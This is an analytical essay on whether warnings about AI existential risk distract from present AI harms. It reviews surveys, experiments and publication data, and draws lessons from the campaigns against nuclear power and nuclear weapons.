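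Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the ethics side's objection the "distraction argument". According to this argument, talent, funding and attention are limited, so whatever goes to an unlikely disaster is unavailable to people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalized groups. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative danger. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies, which find a future superintelligence less awkward to discuss than the products they sell today. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about doomsday tomorrow "when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes.

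The safety side's objection to focusing on present harms is mostly about scale. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct the other issues will no longer matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, told Rolling Stone that he considered the replacement of humans as the leading intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. If they are right, time spent on a biased hiring tool could have gone to a much larger problem. Roytburg and Miller also describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics, which holds that engineers can't easily turn a call for justice or inclusion into a change to a model. This objection is about usefulness, so it could be true even if attention were unlimited.

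### The pause letter and the reply to it

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute released an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

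The letter calling for an AI pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, and four of the paper's authors objected within days. One of them, Timnit Gebru, had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attribute the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, told Reuters for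 *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The two sides agreed more about what to do than this exchange suggests. Campos and Schiff point out that Gebru had set out to start a "Slow AI" movement in 2022. Both sides wanted to slow the companies down, but they did not form an alliance, partly because the ethics researchers thought the letter gave the wrong reasons for doing so. There was also personal resentment. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted similarly when Google forced Gebru out. Campos and Schiff think episodes like these hardened what had begun as a disagreement about priorities.

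The dispute is still bitter in late 2026. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) go beyond the charge of distraction and argue that AI safety researchers define catastrophe in a way that leaves out harm to Black people. They draw on earlier work by Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the movement's ideas to eugenics. Their most concrete evidence comes from AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what would make a company hold back a model. These frameworks typically list biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no comparable trigger for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

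Among experts more generally, concern is spread across many risks, and most experts do not share a single priority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each panel member picked the three risks, from a list of 24, that most concerned them for the period to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8 percent of the panel picked. Concentration of power came next with 23.5 percent, then disinformation with 22.1 percent, and dangerous capabilities tied with the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6 percent.

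### Two theories of scarce attention

The charge of distraction depends on attention being scarce, an idea social scientists have developed in two ways, one of which concerns institutions. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) proposed that social problems compete in "public arenas", such as the news media, each with a finite carrying capacity. A newspaper has one front page a day, and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. Problems also need fresh drama to keep getting attention. Success in one arena helps in others. For example, a newspaper investigation can prompt a hearing, which then produces more news.

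In Geels and Penna's 2015 summary of the model, problems form a hierarchy. A few reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because activists and professionals keep raising them, and most stay on the margins. Problems can move up, as global warming did when heat and drought in the United States in the summer of 1988 made scientists' warnings seem urgent. Those warnings had attracted little public interest before. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably did something similar for AI.

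The model doesn't specify which problems lose attention when another gains it. If editors reserve a fixed amount of space for AI, a story about extinction replaces one about facial recognition. But AI's share of the news can also grow, in which case the extinction story might replace one about housing or a war. Both AI camps could then gain attention at the same time, though each would still notice the other's gains more than its own. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, also question how some issues, such as AIDS, stay in the news for years if competition is so intense.

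The "finite pool of worry" theory holds that individuals have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. Research on the economy gives it some support. Marasco, Romano and Sotis (2023), citing earlier studies, suggest that worry about the environment depends on how worried people are about the economy. The rival theory, affect generalization, holds that worrying about one thing makes a person more anxious in general. It predicts that a frightening story about AI agents would also make people more concerned about AI fraud.

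One of the two scarcity theories can be true without the other. For example, a newspaper can stop covering police use of facial recognition while a reader still cares about it as much as ever.

### Worry and attention during the pandemic

COVID-19 provided a natural experiment because it was a major new worry that arrived suddenly and was unrelated to people's previous opinions about the climate. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the pandemic to test worry and attention separately. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. An earlier presentation of the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention to threats, but that evidence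 for a finite pool of worry is limited.

A British study that followed individuals came to much the same result. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic. They found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. However, the team also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK, and according to The Psychologist, the number about climate change fell over roughly the same period.

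Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people on both occasions, so a change in who answered can't explain their result. But climate change was a familiar subject by 2019, and the researchers suggest that concern about it had become hard to shift. Concern about AI is newer and may be less stable. A pandemic and climate change are also largely separate problems, whereas bias and loss of control are both dangers of the same technology. That similarity could make two AI risks compete for a person's attention, or it could make one remind people of the other.

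If the pandemic results also apply to AI, each side is partly right. Ethics researchers may be right that talk of extinction has pushed their subject out of the conversation, but they would be wrong to infer that the public has stopped caring about it. If public concern persists, a campaign can draw on it when news coverage shifts instead of having to rebuild it.

### Adaptation and cutting emissions

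The distraction argument has also come up in climate policy. Mitigation means cutting the emissions that cause climate change, and adaptation means preparing for its effects, for instance by building sea walls. For years, some people who wanted deep emission cuts worried that talking about adaptation would undermine those cuts. This is a closer parallel than the pandemic because mitigation and adaptation address the same problem. AI safety researchers also have the same worry, that attention to a nearer, more manageable harm will take attention from the larger danger behind it.

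The proposed mechanism, however, is a change in how people see the risk rather than competition for space. *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) describes the fear that discussing adaptation could make climate change look more manageable, so that people see less need to cut emissions. It also describes the opposite possibility, that hearing what adaptation costs could make people more sensitive to the danger. Psychologists call the first effect risk compensation, as when a driver brakes later because the car has airbags, and the second risk salience, as when a driver takes more care after a safety lecture.

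Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested both ideas. In their first experiment, participants read a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions, or reduce vulnerability to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than moderates who read either of the others, and were more willing to subsidize the technology. This looks like risk salience, but the effect did not appear in a second experiment, on air conditioning in municipal buildings. Reading about adaptation did not reduce concern about climate change or support for cutting emissions in either experiment.

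Other results point in the same direction. Evans and colleagues had earlier found that people who first answered questions about adaptation were more willing to cut their own emissions, for instance by flying less, perhaps because thinking about their own area made the threat feel closer. Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh (2016), in *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation*, also note earlier findings that adaptation messages can raise support for mitigation. Carrico and colleagues failed to repeat their own positive result, which is a reason not to promise campaigners a benefit, but there is even less evidence for the feared harm.

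*Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports two experiments in which American adults' preference between the two kinds of policy depended on their party identification and on how the researchers framed adaptation. This doesn't show that adaptation draws support away from mitigation, since someone can prefer sea walls to carbon taxes without ever having supported carbon taxes.

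None of these experiments tracked a government budget. A finance ministry can't spend the same money on a sea wall and on railways, even if voters want both. Officials who feel well protected might also negotiate less hard for emission cuts, which an experiment with newspaper readers would not detect.

The risk-compensation version of the argument deserves more attention in AI than it gets. If companies fix their most visible problems, so that chatbots stop insulting people and hiring tools pass their audits, the public might conclude that AI is under control and become less supportive of stricter limits on advanced systems. Concern about catastrophic risks would then lose support because of success in reducing present harms, rather than because of talk about them. The climate experiments are mildly reassuring on this point because Carrico and colleagues told participants about remedies as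 well as threats.

### Experiments with headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

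One group in each experiment read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact those outcomes would have.

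The table shows how many points the existential-risk headlines moved ratings, compared with no headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly how often a result at least this large would occur by chance if the headlines had no effect, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
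| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
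| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As intended, people who read the existential headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates of the headlines' effect on concern about present harms are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. If the headlines changed this concern at all, they more often raised it slightly, which would fit affect generalization better than a finite pool of worry.

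The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is numerically the largest effect in the table but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who had just read about extinction thought the damage from present harms would be somewhat less serious, as an ethics researcher would predict. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the result is more likely due to chance, but a small effect remains possible.

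In the third experiment, participants also rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had seen. They thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened. Campaigners can be fairly confident that, in mid-2024, concern about existential risks had not displaced the public's concern about present harms.

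The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false, but the evidence is not that strong. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, while the distraction claim is about years of coverage. They also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could give every risk a high score. Someone who worries more about every risk may still put extinction first when asked to choose which problem a government should tackle. The first two experiments included ranking questions, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings.

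Their hypothesis also covers only whether attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms. Safety researchers fear the opposite, that campaigning on deepfakes or lost jobs will leave the public less interested in catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. Concern about AI rises more, they say, when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. A safety group could use these subjects to reach people who would ignore a warning about extinction. But concern about jobs might increase support for retraining schemes and not for limits on advanced AI.

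### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to study whom researchers work with, since opinion surveys provide little information about this. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on ethics or safety. They classified 2,959 of these as purely about ethics, 2,874 as purely about safety and 609 as a mixture.

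They then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The total is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide counts against each community but only once in the total. Researchers were also harder to reach across the divide. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the community labels were assigned at random.

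The gap is real, but there is weaker evidence for Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection across it is extremely fragile. They found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels at random. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, it fell to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels. A few prolific people seem to hold the whole network together, which mostly explains their importance to the safety and ethics divide. Just over half of researchers with two or more papers used some vocabulary from both fields. That test is easy to meet, but the result suggests that many researchers can at least follow the other community's work.

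Co-authorship can't show whether one group takes attention from the other, because groups that never work together can both grow, and groups that cooperate closely can still compete for the same grants. Counts of papers over time are more direct evidence. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. Ethics papers also rose over that period, from 318 (4.6 percent) to 1,213 (6 percent), though safety papers overtook them.

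Safety research therefore seems to have grown mainly by displacing AI research other than ethics. It helped that the conferences almost tripled in size, so the arena's carrying capacity was not fixed. However, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025 at the general machine-learning and language conferences, where most technical researchers publish. And nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the boom in safety, since a doctoral student who chose interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) might otherwise have chosen fairness.

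Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) accounted for 72 percent of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, on dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deceptive models and methods for controlling them, partly because safety researchers publish much of their work through companies and institutes. Even so, safety and ethics papers at these conferences rarely represent a straight choice between preventing extinction and preventing discrimination, and a better understanding of how models work could help with both.

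Silva and Oduro's other main finding is that only 11.3 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics papers. Some of that gap follows from their definitions, which place most research on social bias in the ethics category, as they acknowledge. Their examples are more convincing. Several studies have found that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, work badly for speakers of African American English. Safety measures cause this problem, but the researchers who documented it framed and published their work as ethics, so someone who reads only safety papers could easily miss it. This drawback of separation would exist even if neither community ever took a grant or a reader from the other.

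### Money and legislators' time

People can worry about both present harms and larger risks, but money or time spent on one can't be spent on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

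Changes in attention to present harms are hard to attribute. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into two steps. Talk of existential risk must cause something, such as more hype and investment, and that must then draw effort away from present harms. They think the first step may be backwards, because ChatGPT increased investment in AI and the investment made people more worried about existential risk. An ethics group that lost influence in 2023 may have lost it because of the investment boom rather than because of people warning about existential risk.

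Early signs did not suggest that ethics groups were losing funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ethics and safety groups have mostly had different donors, and a technology billionaire who gave money out of worry about extinction would probably not have given it to a civil rights group otherwise. The trade-off is greater within a single foundation, where organizations compete for the same grants.

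The charge of distraction is probably most plausible when it concerns legislators' time. *Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems* (May, Jochim and Pump, 2013) examines what limits the number of aspects of a problem that American policymakers attend to, and AI has many. The round tables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 were unbalanced. Three dealt with subjects related to catastrophic risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do the work.

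President Biden's executive order, issued in the same week, by contrast covered dangerous models as well as discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. A long document has room for more subjects than a summit, which has only a day or two of ministers' time. Legislators also do not simply follow the most prominent warnings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) describes a House of Lords report that called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

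This evidence suggests that a safety group is unlikely to make its audience stop caring about catastrophe by adding lost jobs or deepfakes to its speeches. But if its only lobbyist spends a year on a deepfake bill, nobody will be working on its other bills. The loss would be smaller if the same bill could also require independent audits, which people on both sides have reason to want. A proposal by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, which Campos and Schiff mention, could help to find other measures that both sides want. It would replace the contrast between short-term and long-term risks with separate questions about which AI capabilities matter, when the effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. Two people who disagree about extinction may still give the same answers about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and could share a lobbyist on that issue.

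## One demand or many: the campaigns against nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Two groups that support the same bill can share a lobbyist, but to hold a march together they must first agree on its demands. A longer list of demands may attract some people and put off others. American opponents of nuclear power and nuclear weapons argued for decades about how much to demand. The campaign against reactors left unusually good evidence, because a utility either finishes a reactor or abandons it. That evidence favours narrow demands, though less firmly than it first appears. The weapons campaigns show what can happen to a narrow demand when a government grants part of it.

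### The reactor opponents' dilemma

In 1979 the sociologist Steven Barkan described a choice that divided the movement against nuclear power. Some activists wanted to focus on stopping plant construction because they feared that broader demands would alienate the public and officials. Others wanted to combine opposition to reactors with demands for wider social change, including workers' rights, gay rights and the end of capitalism. According to *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (Piazza, 2016), the second approach typically made the movement easier for the nuclear industry to attack. Industry representatives questioned the movement's true purpose and portrayed activists as idealists pushing for social change rather than concerned citizens.

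The activists who wanted a broader message also had a serious argument. If utilities built reactors because of how the whole energy business worked, stopping one reactor might only lead to another somewhere else. Elephant Editions' *Strange Victories*, an activist text from 1979, took this view and argued that opposing nuclear power meant opposing capital. But it also criticized people who wanted to link reactors to the atomic bomb by protesting at the Pentagon, and asked why people who had never been to their local utility office should go to Washington. So a group could explain the problem broadly and still choose a single local target.

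Barkan put little weight on ideology when he explained the movement's dilemmas, but Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, based on fieldwork in the Clamshell Alliance in 1978 and 1979, treats it as central. If activists disagree about demands because money and members are scarce, growth should ease the problem, but if they disagree because they have different ideas of what is wrong with society, growth may make it worse.

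William Gamson had already found some support for the narrow strategy. In his sample, groups that focused their demands on a single issue tended to do better than groups with several. As with his finding on schisms, another difference between the groups could explain this. Groups with many demands may also have wanted to replace their opponents, an aim that usually failed. Comparing protests within one movement, all aimed at the same kind of target, removes some of these differences.

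### Which protests preceded cancelled reactors

Alessandro Piazza and Dan Wang made that comparison in *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment* (2020). An earlier version, with full tables, is a chapter of Piazza's thesis. Piazza and Wang started with 241 reactors that American utilities had planned. Their protest data came from a database of more than 23,000 events that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1995. For each event, coders had recorded up to four claims from a list of 170, and up to four tactics. Opposition to nuclear power was among the claims at 341 events.

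Most of these protests took place in cities, and few were at a planned reactor site. Piazza and Wang therefore matched each protest with every reactor project within 100 miles that had regulatory approval but was unfinished, which produced 1,169 protest-reactor pairs. They counted a protest as successful if the utility later cancelled the reactor. Their statistical model estimated the rate of cancellation after a protest, with completion as the other possible outcome. It accounted for the protest's size, duration and distance from the reactor, any violence, recent accidents nearby, the type of reactor and the other reactors in the area.

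In a simpler comparison from the thesis, utilities cancelled 82 of the 112 reactors that had at least one protest within 100 miles (73 percent), but only 30 of the other 129 (23 percent). Nearby accidents made no visible difference. Timing probably explains some of the gap between the two groups. Protests became common after 1975 and peaked in 1979, while cancellations rose from almost none in the early 1970s to more than ten a year in the early 1980s. A reactor finished in 1973 largely predated both. The table gives the main results of the comparison among protests, which is more informative.

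| What differed | Coefficient | Rough change in the rate of cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| One claim besides nuclear power, compared with none | −0.58 to −0.83 | 33 to 44 percent lower |
| Two tactics, compared with one | +0.29 to +0.49 | 12 to 22 percent higher |
| More variety in the claims of other protests nearby | −0.20 | 18 percent lower |
| Other protests nearby more concentrated on a few claims | −0.16 | 15 percent lower |

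The coefficients come from the thesis, and the percentages are calculated from them. The thesis uses logarithms of the number of claims and tactics. The calculations assume that it added one to each number before taking the logarithm, as the ranges it reports suggest. The last two rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a typical amount of variation between pairs.

The first two rows support Piazza and Wang's main conclusion that protests do better when they make fewer claims and use more kinds of action. They argue that this is because public attention is scarce, an idea Hilgartner and Bosk developed for news and legislatures. A second claim competes with the first for attention, while a second tactic gives people another chance to notice the first claim. One version of their model tests whether the two effects depend on each other. In that version, an extra claim made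 almost no difference to protests with a single tactic and hurt only those that used several. This result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The other two rows fit the case for a narrow message less well, because they suggest that an antinuclear protest did worse if people nearby had recently protested about many other things. Two causes that hold separate marches to keep their messages clear may therefore still compete for local attention.

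The type of claim also mattered. The model's separate term for environmental claims is positive and larger than the penalty for making an extra claim. Taking both terms together, a protest against nuclear power that also raised the environment was associated with about twice the cancellation rate of a protest about nuclear power alone. Adding opposition to nuclear weapons made little difference. Only about 3 percent of the pairs involved an environmental claim, so the environmental result could easily be due to chance. Still, it fits the 2020 article's statement that protests are more likely to succeed when their claims are "more specialized to their targets". Pollution is an obvious reason to oppose a power plant, so raising it may strengthen the main demand instead of competing with it.

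### How far to trust the reactor study

The number of pairs makes the study look larger than it is. All of them concern the 112 reactors that had a protest nearby, so the average reactor appears in about ten pairs, and its outcome is counted each time. The thesis's margins of error seem to be calculated as if the pairs were independent. If ten pairs for the same reactor provided no more information than one, the margins would be about three times as wide, and the result for extra claims could not be distinguished from chance. That is the worst case, because protests near the same reactor did make different claims, but the true uncertainty is certainly greater than the tables indicate.

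Extra claims were also rare. Judging from the averages in the thesis, at least four-fifths of the pairs involved a protest with no claim besides nuclear power. The evidence against broad demands therefore comes from at most about 200 pairs, and from fewer protests than that.

Two other results fit badly with the idea that protests worked by winning local attention. Larger protests were not associated with more cancellations. Protests farther from a reactor were associated with slightly more cancellations, although one would expect a crowd five miles away to get more local attention than one ninety miles away. Utilities with plants near cities may have faced other difficulties, such as more effective opposing lawyers, and the protests may have partly reflected those difficulties.

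The data include only the claims that reporters chose to mention. A reporter who thought a protest was unfocused might list every banner in the crowd, while one who admired it might report only the main speech. Piazza and Wang compared the Times with local newspapers and found that the Times hadn't missed any protest linked to the reactors they studied, but this doesn't show that it recorded the protesters' claims accurately.

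They also tried to account for the possibility that some unmeasured feature of a reactor both attracted unfocused protests and made cancellation less likely. They used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the suspected cause but has no other connection to the result. Their instrument was the length of the newspaper article, since a longer article has room to mention more claims. But a longer article also brings a protest more attention, which by their own theory should make cancellation more likely. If that were the only flaw, the method would understate the harm from extra claims. But the Times may also have written at length about reactors that utilities were especially determined to finish, which would make the method overstate the harm. According to the thesis, the results agreed with the main findings, but it doesn't include them.

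Money is probably the most important missing factor. Costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so many reactors would have failed even without protest. Elsewhere in the thesis, Piazza compares cost estimates for 84 reactors and finds no significant difference between finished and cancelled ones, but only ten of the 84 were cancelled. The study is decent evidence that unrelated claims did little to help stop reactors, but it is much less certain whether they did harm, and how much.

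### Broad organizations and larger crowds

Research on the antiwar movement after September 11, 2001 seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Hybrid activism* (Heaney and Rojas, 2014) examines "hybrid" organizations, whose identity spans two or more movements or issues, such as the women's antiwar group Code Pink. People who had been active in other movements were more likely than others to join hybrids. Hybrids also held more central positions in the movement's network of contacts and recruited significantly more people to demonstrations. Heaney and Rojas found no penalty for being a hybrid, although earlier research had suggested that organizations without a clear category lose credibility.

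This is compatible with the reactor study because Heaney and Rojas counted who turned up, while Piazza and Wang counted cancelled reactors. In the reactor data, the size of a protest had no detectable relation to cancellation, so a broad appeal could draw more people without changing a utility's plans.

The studies also looked at different parts of a campaign, since a hybrid identity belongs to an organization, whereas Piazza and Wang counted the claims at an event. A women's group, a union and a church can each recruit in their own way and then march for the same demand. Meyer recommends much the same to opponents of nuclear weapons in *How to Save the World*. He thinks movements grow around simple demands that fit on a placard, and that effective organizers build coalitions of people with very different beliefs. In the campaign against antiballistic missiles, for example, some people wanted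 to preserve nuclear deterrence, which missile defences could undermine, while others saw stopping the missiles as a step towards ending the arms race. They could campaign together because the demand didn't require them to agree about deterrence.

Partial success can strain such a coalition, as happened twice in the campaigns against nuclear weapons.

### The test ban and the decline that followed

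The 1950s movement against nuclear weapons brought together pacifists, scientists, socialists and religious groups. Its main organization was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which had 130 chapters and 25,000 members by 1958, according to Kretschmer. Much of its public support came from fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air nuclear tests spread around the world. Ending tests was a much smaller goal than disarmament, and parents who had never thought about military strategy could see why it mattered for their children.

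In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The movement largely disbanded, and the number of nuclear tests increased. Because the treaty greatly reduced fallout, people who had joined to protect their children's health got most of what they wanted. It did little for those who had hoped a test ban would slow the arms race, and they had lost the allies who might have helped them ask for more.

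Meyer attributes this kind of decline to how governments respond. Once supporters believe officials are managing a problem, another march seems less urgent, even if the problem isn't solved. He goes further and says that arms control protected the arms race from popular movements. That judgement slightly undervalues the test ban, which meant fewer people breathed fallout. But the case does show that a campaign can win its stated demand and weaken itself in the same year.

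Movements do not always decline after a victory. *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2020) found that when a utility cancelled a reactor, antinuclear protest in the area increased. Piazza and Perretti think success emboldened activists, who stayed mobilized after the threat had receded. The thesis version covers about 3,000 American counties and controls for differences between states but apparently not between years, so the national wave of cancellations and protests around 1980 could explain some of the result.

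If the finding is right, the two victories may have differed in what they left to do. Opponents who stopped one reactor could often find another planned within driving distance and fight it with the same demand and skills. The test ban removed the part of the danger that reached people directly, the fallout in their milk. The next step, stopping underground tests or eliminating the weapons themselves, had much less to do with people's daily lives.

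### From many demands to the Freeze

The movement revived in the late 1970s with a broad agenda. Peace groups and local activists formed Mobilization for Survival in 1977 to coordinate their work. Its four goals were to eliminate nuclear weapons, ban nuclear power, stop the arms race and fund human needs. The older peace groups dominated at first, but the broad agenda attracted local environmental groups, and the growth came from them. Their members worried more about reactors and radioactive waste. These groups also attracted far more news coverage and, according to Kretschmer, pushed the coalition towards opposing everything nuclear. The peace groups thought the newcomers lacked a coherent plan, while the newcomers wanted freedom from routine political concerns.

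The Nuclear Freeze campaign, by contrast, made a single demand. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand the demand without knowing about missiles, and because it applied to both countries, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted America to disarm alone. The timing also helped, because President Reagan's administration had begun a large military build-up and some of its officials talked about prevailing in a nuclear war. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, and that November it won in eight of the nine states that voted on it.

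Older and more radical peace groups disliked making the freeze the only issue. They saw the arms race as a symptom of a deeper problem and pointed out that a freeze would leave the other causes of war untouched. Supporters of a narrow campaign replied that other issues would only divide the movement and waste its chance to achieve one main goal. Both sides had to work together on the demonstration in New York on June 12, 1982, during a special session of the United Nations on disarmament. Moderate groups wanted to call for a freeze and little else. Radical pacifists and groups representing Black Americans and other minorities also wanted to address racism, American military intervention and spending on the poor. The eventual message was to freeze and reduce nuclear weapons and move money from the military to human needs.

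As many as a million people came, so the compromise evidently didn't keep them away. Most probably came because they were afraid of nuclear war and would have come whichever message the coalition chose, so the turnout isn't evidence that the wider message attracted people. The dispute had more effect on what the coalition's members could do together afterward.

The campaign next targeted Congress. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. It passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but only after opponents added amendments, including one that would cancel the freeze if the two countries did not agree on reductions within a set time. The resolution was so loose that members could vote both for it and for new weapons. Later that month the House approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

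A simple demand was easy for voters to understand, but politicians could also easily adopt a weaker version of it. A more specific demand, such as cancelling the MX, would have been harder to dilute, but fewer people would have understood why that missile mattered. The Freeze had grown by keeping its demand simple, and it had no agreed way to tell its supporters which version of a freeze was worth having.

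Reagan meanwhile changed how he talked about nuclear weapons, and in 1983 he proposed a missile defence that he said could make such weapons obsolete. He easily won re-election in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. The campaign declined, and in 1987 it merged with SANE. Division contributed to the decline. Kretschmer reports that moderates kept to polite lobbying for gradual cuts while radicals broke into secure sites and hammered on weapons, and that progress stalled as the two wings fought for control. However, the campaign had also benefited from people's fear of the administration, and that fear was fading.

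### What the Freeze achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze that the campaign demanded, but Meyer thinks the campaign shouldn't be judged by that, because movements nearly always ask for more than they get. He credits the Freeze with pressing Reagan to call nuclear war unwinnable and pushing his administration back into arms control. In his account, the return of arms control then gave Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room to continue the reforms that eventually ended the Cold War. Military spending still rose and NATO placed new missiles in Europe, so the early gains were mostly in words and negotiations.

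The first part of this account is the most convincing. The Reagan administration had shown little interest in arms control, but it changed its message just as the movement was growing. In April 1982, a few weeks after the Vermont votes, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. The following month, he proposed new talks on long-range weapons.

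Each further step has more competing explanations. Some historians give most of the credit to Reagan, who privately hated nuclear weapons and hoped to abolish them. Others say the military build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate, or stress the weak Soviet economy and Gorbachev's convictions. Pressure from European governments and the large protests in their countries also mattered. These explanations are compatible. For instance, Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons might have had little effect on policy until the protests made talks politically attractive. But if Gorbachev would have pursued reform anyway, the Freeze had much less to do with the end of the Cold War than Meyer suggests.

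His method, which looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without protest, can't fully settle this. The end of the Cold War has many other possible explanations, and the conclusion depends on how much weight one gives them.

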